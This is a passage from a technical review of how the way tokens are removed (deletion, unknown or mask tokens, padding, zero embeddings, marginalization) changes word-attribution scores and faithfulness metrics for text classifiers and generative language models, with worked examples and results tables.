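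The first two words have different effects under the two options, but the output after removing both is 96.4 either way. The third step therefore starts from the same value, and the original identity applies with 96.4 in place of f(x). The two effects of "solemn" differ by 16.3 points, the difference between 88.0 and 71.7.

Some of the contrast comes from measuring in probabilities, which change little near 100% and more easily at lower values. In log-odds, "solemn" accounts for 63% of the total fall with the unknown token and 48% with deletion. That word still ranks first under both options, and "beautiful" and "images" still swap places.

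The removals are cumulative, so only the first step is true leave-one-out. The fall for "solemn" measures its effect after "beautiful" and "images" have been removed, when little other praise is left. Removing "solemn" from the complete fragment might have had a much smaller effect. When Crothers and colleagues then removed "The", the output rose again, to 86.0 with the unknown token and 94.2 with deletion. Few people would take "The" as evidence against a positive label, so the low value of 71.7 is probably due partly to the odd input and partly to the loss of "solemn".

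The two class scores for the full fragment, 0.09 and 99.1, don't add up to 100, and neither do the scores after masking "beautiful", 0.24 and 97.6. Both pairs would add up to 100 if the decimal point in the negative-class scores were moved one place, to give 0.9 and 2.4. The error is probably in those scores, which the calculation above doesn't use.

This example covers one fragment and one classifier, so it can't show how often such changes occur. Crothers and colleagues chose it to illustrate a different problem, that the label stays positive however many words they remove. So they probably didn't pick it for a large difference between the two options.

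### Shapley values share out a different total

Shapley methods average over different orders of adding tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens, a and b. Starting from a text with everything removed, we add a and then b, and credit each token with the change in output when it arrives:

[f(a) − f(nothing)] + [f(a, b) − f(a)] = f(a, b) − f(nothing)

The output in the middle cancels, and the same happens with any number of tokens in any order. Averaging over all the orders therefore doesn't change the total:

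sum of all Shapley values = f(x) − f(x with everything removed)

*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) uses this rule as a constraint in the estimation. When two removal options are compared, f(x) again cancels, so the totals differ by the same amount as the outputs for the two empty texts. Leave-one-out scores have no fixed total, and they don't depend on the empty text unless the input has only one token.

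For example, take the text "superb acting", with a probability of 0.90 for "positive". Let the output be 0.85 with only "superb" left, 0.55 with only "acting" left, and 0.50 with nothing left. The Shapley values are

superb: ½ · [(0.85 − 0.50) + (0.90 − 0.55)] = 0.35

acting: ½ · [(0.55 − 0.50) + (0.90 − 0.85)] = 0.05

If another option changes only the output on the empty text, to 0.70, the values become 0.25 and −0.05. Their total falls from 0.40 to 0.20, and "acting" changes from weak support to weak opposition. The leave-one-out scores are 0.35 and 0.05 under both options.

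Both Shapley values fell by 0.10 because each token comes first in half of the orders. In a text of n tokens, each comes first in 1/n of the orders, so raising only the empty text's output by c lowers every value by c/n. This doesn't change the tokens' ranking, but it can change their signs and their shares of the total. Switching to another removal option usually also changes the outputs for texts with only some tokens removed, which can change the ranking.

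Two small examples from Mohammadi show how much can depend on these outputs. In one, the input consists of an attribute, such as a price, and the wording around it. With the original wording, the output is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is absent. With the wording masked, the output is −C in both cases. The attribute's share of the total is then

share = 1 / (2 · (C + 1))

The share is one half if C is 0 and one tenth if C is 4, even though the model treats the attribute the same way whenever the wording is intact.

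In the other example, two words are redundant. The output is 0 with neither word and 2 with either or both. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of zero, because the other makes up for its loss, while the Shapley values are both 1. If a different way of removing words raised the output with neither word to 2, the Shapley values would also be zero. The Shapley values in this example therefore depend entirely on the model's output when both words are removed.

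Other methods whose scores must add up also depend on this choice. *DeltaTrace* (2026) attributes the log-probability of a stored response to chosen tokens of the prompt. Its scores add up to the difference in log-probability between the original prompt and a version in which those tokens have the embedding of the end-of-sequence token, so another filler would change the total. Integrated gradients depends on its baseline in the same way, which is why *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says the baseline determines what the attribution measures.

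### A comparison that its own test decided

Kim and colleagues compared padding, the unknown token and marginalization on classifiers of film reviews. They call padding "zero erasure" because the padding token is number 0 in BERT's vocabulary, but this method does not set the embedding to zero. With padding, punctuation and words such as "to" often got high scores, and neutral words scored on average more than three times as high as they did with marginalization.

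They also took 100 correctly classified positive reviews and checked whether the words annotators had marked as positive were among each review's ten highest-scoring tokens. Marginalization placed 72% of these words in the top ten, and padding placed 64%. Sentences in this dataset have about 20 tokens, so a random ranking would put about half of the words there. The check also assumes the classifier relies on the words people find positive.

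Their main evidence was the area under the curve of the falling probability as they replaced the highest-scoring tokens. A smaller area is better. The curve depends on the order of the tokens, not the size of their scores, so any real difference in area means the options rank the tokens differently.

This test favours marginalization, because both the test and the method fill the gaps with words from BERT. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own classifier, added plain deletion as a fourth option, and drew a second curve by deleting the tokens. The table shows the areas under the curves for the film reviews.

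| Option used for the scores | Kim and colleagues, gaps filled by BERT | Pham and colleagues, gaps filled by BERT | Pham and colleagues, tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalization | 0.4972 | 0.4922 | 0.4732 |
| Padding | 0.5284 | 0.4970 | 0.4374 |
| Unknown token | 0.5170 | 0.5047 | 0.4464 |
| Deletion | – | 0.5065 | 0.4241 |

Marginalization scores best when the test fills the gaps with BERT and worst when it deletes the tokens, and the reverse holds for deletion. On sentence pairs from e-SNLI, marginalization was again best when BERT filled the gaps (0.2816) and worst when the tokens were deleted (0.3912), where deletion was best (0.2506). The film reviews showed a similar pattern when RoBERTa supplied the words instead of BERT. Each test thus favours the method that handles missing tokens the same way the test does, so the result of Kim and colleagues gives little reason to prefer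 marginalization.

Pham and colleagues also did not reproduce the unknown token's small lead over padding, which did better in all six of their comparisons. The classifiers may explain the difference, because two barely trained symbols could easily rank differently from one model to the next.

### How closely the scores agree

Harbecke and Alt directly measured how closely word scores agree under different removal options, using RoBERTa classifiers on three tasks. The classifiers predict how two sentences are related in MNLI, the sentiment of film reviews in SST-2, and whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA. For each text, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the word scores under two removal options, then averaged the correlations over all texts. The table comes from the full set of correlations, which Harbecke published later.

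| Task | Deletion and unknown token | Deletion and BERT's words | Unknown token and BERT's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| SST-2 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| CoLA | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The Pearson correlation is 1 if one set of scores is a positive multiple of the other, with or without an added constant. Differences in scale therefore can't explain these values, and the relative sizes of the scores must differ. Because this isn't a rank correlation, a single word with a very high score under both options can raise it even if the other words change order. It also doesn't show how many signs agree.

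Agreement is low on CoLA because BERT tends to fill a gap with a word that makes the sentence grammatical. In "John paid me against the book.", replacing "against" with "for" turns an unacceptable sentence into an acceptable one, and the highest score is 0.99. In "This teacher is a genius.", BERT's replacements leave the sentence acceptable, and no word scores above 0.056. Among confident and correct predictions, the highest score averaged 0.893 in unacceptable sentences and 0.172 in acceptable ones.

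Deletion and the unknown token have the opposite effect because they often make a correct sentence ungrammatical. Harbecke found that they give higher scores in acceptable sentences. The removal method therefore determines in which sentences words seem to matter. A grammar classifier is an extreme case, but a sentiment classifier that reacts to broken grammar would show a milder form of the same effect.

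Scores can differ even within one option. Pham and colleagues ran marginalization with all sufficiently likely words and again with only the ten most likely. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.72, about as high as the best agreement that Harbecke and Alt found between different options, though the comparison is rough because the classifiers differ. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between using 100 candidates and using the whole vocabulary, so ten may be too few. For Shapley values, *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* found that scores from small samples depend heavily on the random seed. It is therefore worth running the same option twice with different seeds before concluding that the removal option caused a disagreement.

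In the flight-choice study described earlier, Mohammadi reported rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.65 between attributions computed with underscores in place of absent tokens and those computed with random tokens. Sampling noise may account for some of the disagreement.

Agreement seems to be higher on questions that don't concern single words, such as the share of credit that prices and travel times received in Mohammadi's study. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) scored the connections between components inside a GPT-2 sentiment classifier. Using "neutral", "blank" and "abc" as replacement words produced rankings that all correlated strongly with the ranking from "<mask>".

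Changing how absent tokens are represented can also leave the ranking of attribution methods in an evaluation unchanged. *SyntaxShap* (2024) found the same order for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B whether it hid the unimportant tokens from attention or replaced them with random ones. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) switched from zero embeddings to visible padding, and its own methods ranked the same relative to the others on LLaMA and Qwen models. These results are averages over many texts, which can stay the same while the scores of individual words change, so they don't show that the ranking of words in a particular explanation is reliable.

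## How the choice changes the evaluation of rationales

Researchers use comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores to decide which attribution method best identifies the tokens a model relied on. Computing these scores also involves removing tokens, so researchers choose a removal method both when they make the explanation and when they score it. The two choices can differ, but an attribution method tends to score better when they match.

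The reason is easiest to see with a one-word rationale, because its comprehensiveness is its leave-one-out score under the test's removal option. Suppose two methods disagree about whether "acting" or "but" matters more in "The acting is superb but the plot is thin". In the invented example used earlier, deleting "acting" lowers the model's output by 0.10 and deleting "but" lowers it by 0.04, whereas masking them lowers it by 0.04 and 0.12 respectively. "Acting" therefore scores higher on a test that deletes words, and "but" on one that masks them. No method can outscore leave-one-out with deletion on a one-word test that deletes, because leave-one-out selects the word whose deletion lowers the output most. Another method can outscore it on longer rationales, since deleting several words together may have a different effect from deleting each alone, but leave-one-out still has an advantage.

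Pham and colleagues found that each of their tests on film reviews favoured the method that treated missing tokens as the test did. They conclude that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle, but they did not measure it on those two scores. Extending the result to comprehensiveness takes little inference, because their tests average the model's output as up to 20% of the tokens are removed, and comprehensiveness subtracts a similar average from f(x), which is the same for every method. Sufficiency removes most of the text, so its bias could be larger or smaller.

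### The removal rule in ERASER

DeYoung et al. barely specify how ERASER removes tokens. They write of removing, stripping, erasing or deleting them, and name no replacement symbol. Hase et al. and Liu et al. both take this to mean deletion. ERASER's two scores remain in wide use, and in 2025 Aghababaei et al. still described them as widely recognised as reliable and effective.

In the benchmark's first results, LIME scored best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of the seven datasets, ahead of attention weights and gradients. LIME usually deletes words to make its altered texts, so it probably matched the test's way of removing words, whereas attention weights and gradients involve no removal. LIME may also have found the important words more reliably, but these results can't separate that from the advantage of matching the test.

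DeYoung and colleagues average over five shares of removed tokens, but their formula has six terms and divides by six. Taken literally, the extra term for comprehensiveness removes no tokens and adds zero. The extra term for sufficiency keeps no tokens, so it adds the drop in the model's output from the full text to an empty one. The output for an empty text would then enter every sufficiency score with a weight of one sixth. This doesn't change the order of explanations for one model, but it can affect a comparison between models.

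They also report the scores of random rankings as a reference point, because the scores depend on the model. For their BERT-based classifiers, a random ranking had a sufficiency of 0.487 on e-SNLI but only 0.081 on MultiRC. A sufficiency of 0.35 would therefore be better than chance on e-SNLI and far worse on MultiRC.

### Searching for the best score

An explanation can match its test even more closely than leave-one-out does if it comes from a search for the best score, as in the work of Hase and colleagues. Their random search draws random sets of tokens of the permitted size, runs the model on each altered text, and keeps the set with the best score. Their parallel local search starts from ten random sets, tries neighbouring sets, and keeps a change only if the score improves. They typically allowed each method 1,000 passes through the model per explanation, and all the searches removed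 tokens by attention masking.

Random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 percentage points. Unlike LIME, it checks every candidate against sufficiency as it searches.

The researchers ran these methods on ordinary BERT classifiers and on classifiers they had also trained on altered texts. They used ten models of each type and 500 texts per dataset. They never removed tokens from a question or claim that came with a text. The table shows the results of random search in percentage points.

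| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, with altered texts | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, with altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.4 | 84.6 | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| BoolQ | 55.8 | 31.6 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.8 | 26.5 | −17.1 | −12.7 |
| FEVER | 32.5 | 18.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| MultiRC | 35.3 | 22.2 | −7.4 | −6.0 |

Comprehensiveness was lower on every dataset after training on altered texts. Sufficiency, where lower is better, got much worse on SNLI and changed by less than five points elsewhere.

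Hase and colleagues explain that when altered inputs are unfamiliar, it is easier to find a set of tokens that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. A search reports the best of many tries, so its result depends on how much the outputs vary as well as on their average. Suppose that removing a random set of ten tokens lowers the probability by 0.10 on average in two classifiers, but with a standard deviation of 0.03 in one and 0.15 in the other. If the falls follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 tries will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average:

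steady classifier: 0.10 + 3.2 · 0.03 ≈ 0.20

erratic classifier: 0.10 + 3.2 · 0.15 = 0.58

The rationale that the search finds for the erratic classifier has almost three times the comprehensiveness of the one it finds for the other classifier, although a typical set of ten tokens matters equally in both.

Comprehensiveness may also be lower because training on texts with most of their tokens hidden teaches a classifier to predict the label from whatever remains, so that it depends less on any particular tokens. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. A classifier that predicts well from fragments should also need fewer tokens to reach its prediction, which would improve sufficiency. But sufficiency got much worse on SNLI, so at least on that dataset, unfamiliar inputs seem to have inflated the ordinary classifiers' scores.

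Integrated gradients doesn't search for a good score, and its sufficiency improved on all five datasets, for example from 43.8 to 32.9 on SNLI. This fits the explanation that a mediocre selection of tokens scores better on a classifier that can handle fragments, while a search can no longer benefit from the odd fragments that happened to produce high confidence.

The training also changed whether Anchors or LIME had better sufficiency on SNLI. Anchors, which searches for a small set of words that nearly always leads to the same prediction, did better than LIME on ordinary classifiers (11.9 against 20.0) but worse on classifiers trained on altered texts (31.0 against 27.1). Parallel local search had the best sufficiency on all five datasets with both types of classifier.

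Hase and colleagues call it a mistake to prefer an ordinary classifier for its better explanation scores, since the difference comes from the model's unintended behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

### Two classifiers for toxic comments

Crothers and colleagues studied the use of such scores to compare models. Earlier work had found lower scores for RoBERTa than for BERT and suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable. Crothers and colleagues tested a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier on each of four datasets: film reviews (SST-2), tweets about climate change, and two sets of online comments, from Wikipedia and Civil Comments, which the models classify as toxic or not.

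Their score, called fidelity, replaces tokens with the unknown token, starting with the highest attribution, until the predicted label changes. If this takes C of a text's N tokens, then

fidelity = 1 − average of C/N

If the label never changes, the text is scored as if C equaled N and adds nothing to the score. The attributions came from integrated gradients with a zero baseline, so the explanation and its test used different removal options. The fidelity figures are based on about 200 texts per classifier.

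| | SST-2 | Wikipedia | Civil Comments | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Fidelity, BERT | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
| Fidelity, RoBERTa | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Label never changed, BERT | 35.0% | 9.0% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| Label never changed, RoBERTa | 35.5% | 86.0% | 94.0% | 14.0% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers perform almost equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. RoBERTa's label stayed the same throughout the masking in 86% of the comments, while BERT's did so in only 9%.

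About 91% of these comments are not toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. Crothers and colleagues therefore regard RoBERTa's low fidelity as arguably a strength. BERT's behaviour is stranger. Its label changed in 91% of the comments, so it must have classified most of the harmless ones as toxic at some point as unknown tokens replaced their words.

These figures suggest that each classifier may give the same label to every text that consists almost entirely of unknown tokens. If so, only comments that started with that label can keep it throughout masking. If RoBERTa's label for such texts is "not toxic", up to about 91% of the comments can keep their label, and 86% did. If BERT's is "toxic", only about 9% can, and 9% did. The gap in fidelity would then come mostly from each model's label for these texts, which fine-tuning probably never determined.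 Crothers and colleagues don't report the labels for fully masked texts, so this remains a conjecture.

Fidelity also mixes two questions, whether the label changes and how soon. Dividing it by the share of comments whose label changed gives the average for those comments alone:

BERT: 30.4 / 0.91 ≈ 33

RoBERTa: 11.8 / 0.14 ≈ 84

Among the comments whose label changed, the change came after removing about 16% of the tokens for RoBERTa and about 67% for BERT, so RoBERTa did far better by this measure. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two groups contain different comments and RoBERTa's has only about 28. But it shows that a low fidelity score doesn't necessarily mean the attributions are poor.

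Scores that average the fall in probability have a related problem because the probability of the original label can rise again as more tokens are removed, as in the "solemn words" example. Models differ in when this happens.

### How far masked texts drift

Crothers and colleagues also measured how masking changes the models' internal vectors. They averaged the vectors in the second-to-last layer to get one vector per text, and averaged these to get a centre for each dataset. They then masked more and more tokens and compared the resulting vectors with the original centre by cosine similarity.

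The masked texts moved away from the centre on every dataset. With half the average text length masked, the climate tweets shifted by 0.46 in BERT and 0.34 in RoBERTa. The vectors of different texts also became more alike, as expected when the same token replaces words in all the texts.

Masking a token had the greatest effect in short texts. The film reviews averaged 12 tokens, and masking two moved them far from the originals in a two-dimensional map of the vectors. The Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens and moved less. They also moved less in RoBERTa than in BERT, which Crothers and colleagues suggest may be why RoBERTa's label so rarely changed.

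Drift is weaker evidence of a problem than label changes. A text that has lost half its words should have a different vector, even in a model that handles the loss well. The study also doesn't show how far an ordinary short text lies from the centre, which would provide a baseline for judging the size of the shifts. Two models may also spread their vectors differently, so a shift of 0.46 in one isn't necessarily more serious than a shift of 0.34 in the other.

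### Masking as an attack

Masking until the label changes resembles an adversarial attack, which alters a text slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In one example, a classifier changed an article's label from world news to business news when an attack replaced "vote" with "election", and also when masking replaced "vote" with the unknown token. The article's subject stayed the same in both cases, so high fidelity here means that the classifier is easy to fool.

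Earlier small experiments had suggested that training on attacked texts raises faithfulness scores. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 classifiers on equal parts of ordinary and attacked texts and found no consistent effect. On ordinary Civil Comments, RoBERTa's fidelity rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9, depending on the type of attack used in training. On film reviews, it went from 45.5 to between 42.0 and 49.2. Explanations of the Civil Comments classifier are unlikely to have improved so much while those for film reviews stayed the same. A change in how the classifier labels masked comments could explain much of the rise.

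### Comparing models or comparing explanations

Crothers and colleagues advise against comparing models by such scores, but they consider the scores meaningful for comparing explanations of one model. The distinction is reasonable because two explanations of the same model share its output on the full text and on the fully masked text. For example, if a classifier never calls a masked comment toxic, every ranking of a harmless comment's tokens gets a fidelity of zero. Two models, however, can differ in these outputs. Earlier work that Crothers and colleagues cite found large differences in fidelity even between models that differed only in their random starting weights.

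Comparing explanations within one model can still mislead, because their ranking may depend on how well each one matches the test. The results for Anchors and LIME also show that a ranking found on ordinary classifiers may not hold for classifiers that have learned to handle altered inputs.

Some researchers try to make models comparable by dividing each score by that of a random explanation, as in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024). This cancels a model's sensitivity to removal if it changes all scores by the same factor, but not if it depends on which tokens are missing. Dividing also exaggerates small differences when the random score is close to zero. For example, a score of 0.02 looks twice as good as chance if the random score is 0.01.

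### Soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The ordinary scores use only the ranking of the tokens. If two methods both put "acting" and "superb" at the top, their two-word rationales get the same result, even if one method scores the words 0.9 and 0.1 and the other scores both 0.5. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes soft versions that use the size of the scores. These are also meant to avoid removing whole tokens, because removing them makes inputs unfamiliar to the model.

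Let a(i) be the attribution of token i, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every number k in the token's embedding, the method randomly draws e(i, k), which is either 0 or 1, and computes

x′(i, k) = e(i, k) · x(i, k)

The probability of drawing a 1 is a(i) for sufficiency and 1 − a(i) for comprehensiveness. A token with an attribution of 0.9 therefore keeps about 90% of its numbers in the sufficiency test and about 10% in the comprehensiveness test.

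Zhao and Aletras then compare the fall in probability with the fall that results from setting every embedding to zero. Let

D = max(0, f(x) − f(x′))

D₀ = max(0, f(x) − f(all zeros))

Their formulas then simplify to

soft sufficiency = 1 − D / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D / D₀

Each formula uses its own altered input x′, and higher is better for both.

Dividing by D₀ is meant to make models and tasks more comparable, but it makes every score depend on the output for an all-zero text. Suppose the model's probability is 0.90 for a review, 0.70 for the softly altered version, and 0.50 for the all-zero text. Soft comprehensiveness is then 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. If the probability for the all-zero text were 0.85 instead, the score would be 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, although the other two probabilities are unchanged. If it were 0.90 or above, the score would be undefined.

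To test their evaluation scores, Zhao and Aletras checked how often each score ranked a real attribution above a random one for the same text. They used BERT-type classifiers on four datasets and five attribution methods. The table shows the average share of successes.

| Score | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

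The soft versions did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but three of these four averages are below the 50% success rate of a coin toss. Ties may partly explain this. The formulas count every rise in probability as a fall of zero, so two explanations can easily get the same score, and a tie doesn't count as a success. Even so, a rate of 0.529 means either that the score is poor at recognising real attributions or that these attributions are little better than random ones.

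DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity on the text with its activity on a zero embedding, also ranked differently under ordinary and soft comprehensiveness. Its success rate was among the lowest of the five methods with the ordinary score (0.372) and the highest with the soft one (0.561). The soft test also uses zeros, which may have favored DeepLIFT, but integrated gradients had a zero baseline too and improved the least.

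### Random scores that keep eighty words

Zhao and Shan adapted the soft scores to generative models. Instead of the fall in one label's probability, they use the change in the probabilities p(j) of all possible next tokens, measured by the Hellinger distance:

H = √( ½ · Σⱼ (√p(j) − √p′(j))² )

H is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It replaces D and D₀ in the formulas, and negative soft sufficiency values count as zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes this version as making one draw per token, so each token either keeps its whole embedding or loses it entirely.

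They found that the scores depend heavily on how high a method's attributions are overall. The sufficiency test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution, so the expected number kept is the sum of the attributions. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21. Random attributions also had a higher soft sufficiency, 0.132 compared with 0.089 for the best of the four methods, apparently because they kept more words.

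To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's attributions s(i) to a power α, choosing α so that the average over the m tokens equals a target share π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ s(i)^α = π

Raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that they average π, gives every method the same expected number of surviving words and preserves its ranking of the tokens. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The averages are 0.50 and 0.36. For π = 0.50, α is 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second. Both methods then have the same scores, so they tie. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 5% to 95%, with 15 random draws for each, and measure the area under the resulting curve.

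After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, Llama and Mistral. But on comprehensiveness, they still beat attention weights, Value Zeroing and ReAGent on one model, and two gradient-based methods on the other.

Grad-ELLM, an attribution method from the same paper, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. Huang and Chan designed it to give graded scores to many tokens instead of high scores to a few. They acknowledge that this suits soft scores better than tests that remove the top-ranked tokens, so a match between explanation and test may have helped Grad-ELLM here too.

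### Every altered input still contains zeros

The correction equalises how many words are kept, but not how the zeros that replace the others affect the model. When a single random draw determines whether a whole embedding is kept or set to zero, each altered input consists of intact tokens and zero embeddings. This is ordinary removal with zero embeddings, repeated for different random selections, and only the average is soft. Hase and colleagues found that zero embeddings can lower accuracy far more than the mask token does.

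Zeroing individual numbers in the embeddings avoids most all-zero embeddings, but it changes nearly every token. If a share q of a token's numbers is kept and they are all of similar size, the cosine similarity between its old and new embeddings is about √q, which is 0.95 for q = 0.9, 0.71 for q = 0.5 and 0.32 for q = 0.1. A Llama-type model then normalizes the vector to its usual length, so the first layer receives a full-sized vector pointing in a direction that no real token has.

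Zhao and Aletras point out that their method is a special case of dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen numbers inside a model to zero. BERT is trained with dropout, but dropout usually removes only about 10% of the numbers and scales up the rest to compensate. A token with a low attribution loses far more of its numbers in the sufficiency test. Zhao and Aletras consider the soft scores more robust to unfamiliar inputs, but they tested only how well the scores can be used to identify real attributions, not how familiar the altered inputs are to the model.

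Huang and Chan concede that their altered embeddings may still differ from those of natural text. They also offer a version of the test that reuses the original text's attention weights, so that zero embeddings can't redirect attention. Like Value Zeroing, this version measures what the model takes from a token under its original attention pattern, not how it would process a text without that token.

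### Retraining after removal

ROAR (remove and retrain), a method from Hooker and colleagues, trains new models on the altered texts so that these texts resemble the models' training data. Pham and colleagues used ROAR in the six comparisons of deletion with marginalization described earlier, which took 60 training runs.

Only one of the six comparisons showed a significant difference, which favoured deletion (p = 0.037). If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 26% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence for deletion and no evidence for marginalization. The difference appeared when the retraining test itself deleted tokens, so retraining doesn't make the choice of removal option irrelevant.

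Retraining can also leak the label. Suppose an attribution method always gives its highest score to the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one. If mask tokens replace these words, a new classifier can learn the label from the position of the mask. Its accuracy will stay high even if the removed words were important.

A new classifier can also learn from evidence that the original one ignored. If the original relied on "superb" but most positive reviews also contain "wonderful", removing "superb" may hardly affect the new classifier. Retraining therefore shows which words are useful for learning the task rather than which words a particular model uses.

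Hase and colleagues add that ROAR can only evaluate explanations in large sets. EVAL-X, which they also discuss, can score individual explanations because it trains a separate evaluation model on altered inputs, but that model may react differently from the one being explained. Training the classifier itself on altered texts avoids both problems, but this has to be planned before the classifier goes into use.

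### Reporting several removal options

Keeping the original model and scoring each explanation under several removal options takes less computation. Liu and colleagues did this but published only averages. The table shows how averaging affects the film-review results of Pham and colleagues given earlier, where lower scores are better.

| Option used for the scores | Tokens deleted in the test | Gaps filled by BERT in the test | Average |
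|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.465 |
| Padding | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.467 |
| Unknown token | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.476 |
| Marginalization | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.483 |

Deletion has the best average even though it came last in one of the two tests. The results differ more in the test that deletes tokens, so that test has more influence on the average.

The separate columns are more useful. Padding did better than the unknown token in both tests, and neither test inserts either symbol, so a match between method and test can't explain the difference. For deletion and marginalization, each test matches one of the two methods, so only a test that matches neither could help decide between them.

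Agreement between removal options is stronger evidence if the options have different weaknesses. Removing "not" from "The film is not good" by deletion or attention masking turns the sentence into praise, so the two methods may agree on a misleading score. The mask token marks the gap, so it is a better check on either method. Comparing removal options could also test the conjecture about the Wikipedia classifiers. If BERT's fidelity is higher because of how it responds to unknown tokens, much of its lead over RoBERTa should disappear when the test deletes tokens instead of replacing them with unknown ones.

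## Removing tokens from the prompts of generative models

Most decoder-only models have no mask token, so one of the two options that did least harm to BERT-type classifiers is unavailable. Besides the text to be explained, a chat prompt contains special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and usually an instruction. If someone removes the marker that ends the user's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The output is also a stretch of text, so there is no single label whose probability one can compare before and after removing a token.

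Researchers avoid damaging the prompt's format by limiting which tokens they remove. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question and a passage, and removed tokens only from the passage. Someone who edits the text itself can protect the format by changing the user's message before the software adds the turn markers.

### Scoring a fixed response

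To get a number out of a whole response, one can store the response that the model gave to the full prompt and measure how likely the model is to produce it again after the removal. *DeltaTrace* defines the score of a response y to a prompt x as

F(x; y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of one response token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. The sum is the log-probability of the whole response. The effect of a removal is then

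ΔF = F(original prompt; y) − F(altered prompt; y)

Suppose the prompt contains the review "The acting is superb but the plot is thin" and a question about whether the reviewer liked the film. The model outputs "Mostly yes", with a probability of 0.40 for "Mostly" and 0.90 for "yes" given "Mostly". Without "superb", these fall to 0.10 and 0.60. The probability of the whole response falls by a factor of six, from 0.36 to 0.06, so ΔF is log(0.36/0.06), or about 1.79.

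Because ΔF is a sum over the response's tokens, small effects can add up in long responses. If a removal makes each token of a 300-token response 1% less likely, ΔF is about 3. If it lowers the probability of the one word that contains the answer from 0.90 to 0.30, ΔF is only 1.1. An odd filler in the prompt could plausibly make every token slightly less likely, and in a long response this could outweigh a change in the answer. Scoring only the answer avoids this problem.

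But scoring only the answer can make an important word seem unimportant when the response includes reasoning. Suppose the stored response is "The reviewer calls the acting superb, so yes". Removing "superb" from the prompt leaves it in the response, where the model can still use it to predict "yes", so the probability of "yes" hardly changes. Scoring the whole response also captures the removal's effect on the probability of "superb" where the response first mentions it. DeltaTrace allows either choice and scores the full response in most of its tests.

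Lan and colleagues instead let the model write a new response after each removal and compared it with the original. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Generating a new response shows what the model would write without the removed token, but ROUGE-L also drops when the wording changes and the meaning doesn't. They also measured the perplexity of the generated text, which can stay low even if the answer changes, as long as the model is confident in the new one.

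The recent papers differ in what they put in place of the removed tokens:

| Source | Substitute | What it is used for | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeltaTrace* | The end-of-sequence token at the same positions | Computing and testing attributions | None |
| *Jacobian Scopes* | Zero embeddings | Testing attributions | Consistency with earlier work |
| *Jacobian Scopes* | Visible padding | Repeating the test | Checks the result with a filler that keeps length and positions |
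| Lan and colleagues | Attention masking | Testing attributions | Deletion would shift positions and require new tokenization |
| *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* | The mask token of a diffusion model | Computing attributions | The model learned to read it as missing information |

### A passage of end-of-sequence tokens

DeltaTrace runs the model twice on the same stored response, once with the original prompt and once with every token to be explained replaced by the end-of-sequence token. It then divides ΔF among the replaced tokens without any further removals.

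To do this, it works backwards through the model, one operation at a time. Ordinary gradients use the slope at the original input, which can be zero even when a large change in the input matters. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs:

slope = (output in original run − output in altered run) / (input in original run − input in altered run)

When an operation multiplies two quantities that both change, DeltaTrace splits the joint effect equally between them. For example, suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 in the altered run to 0.6 in the original, and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8. The weight's share is its change times the average value, 0.4 · 2 = 0.8, and the value's share is its change times the average weight, 2 · 0.4 = 0.8. These shares add up to the full rise of 1.6. Because every step preserves the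 total in this way, the token scores add up to ΔF.

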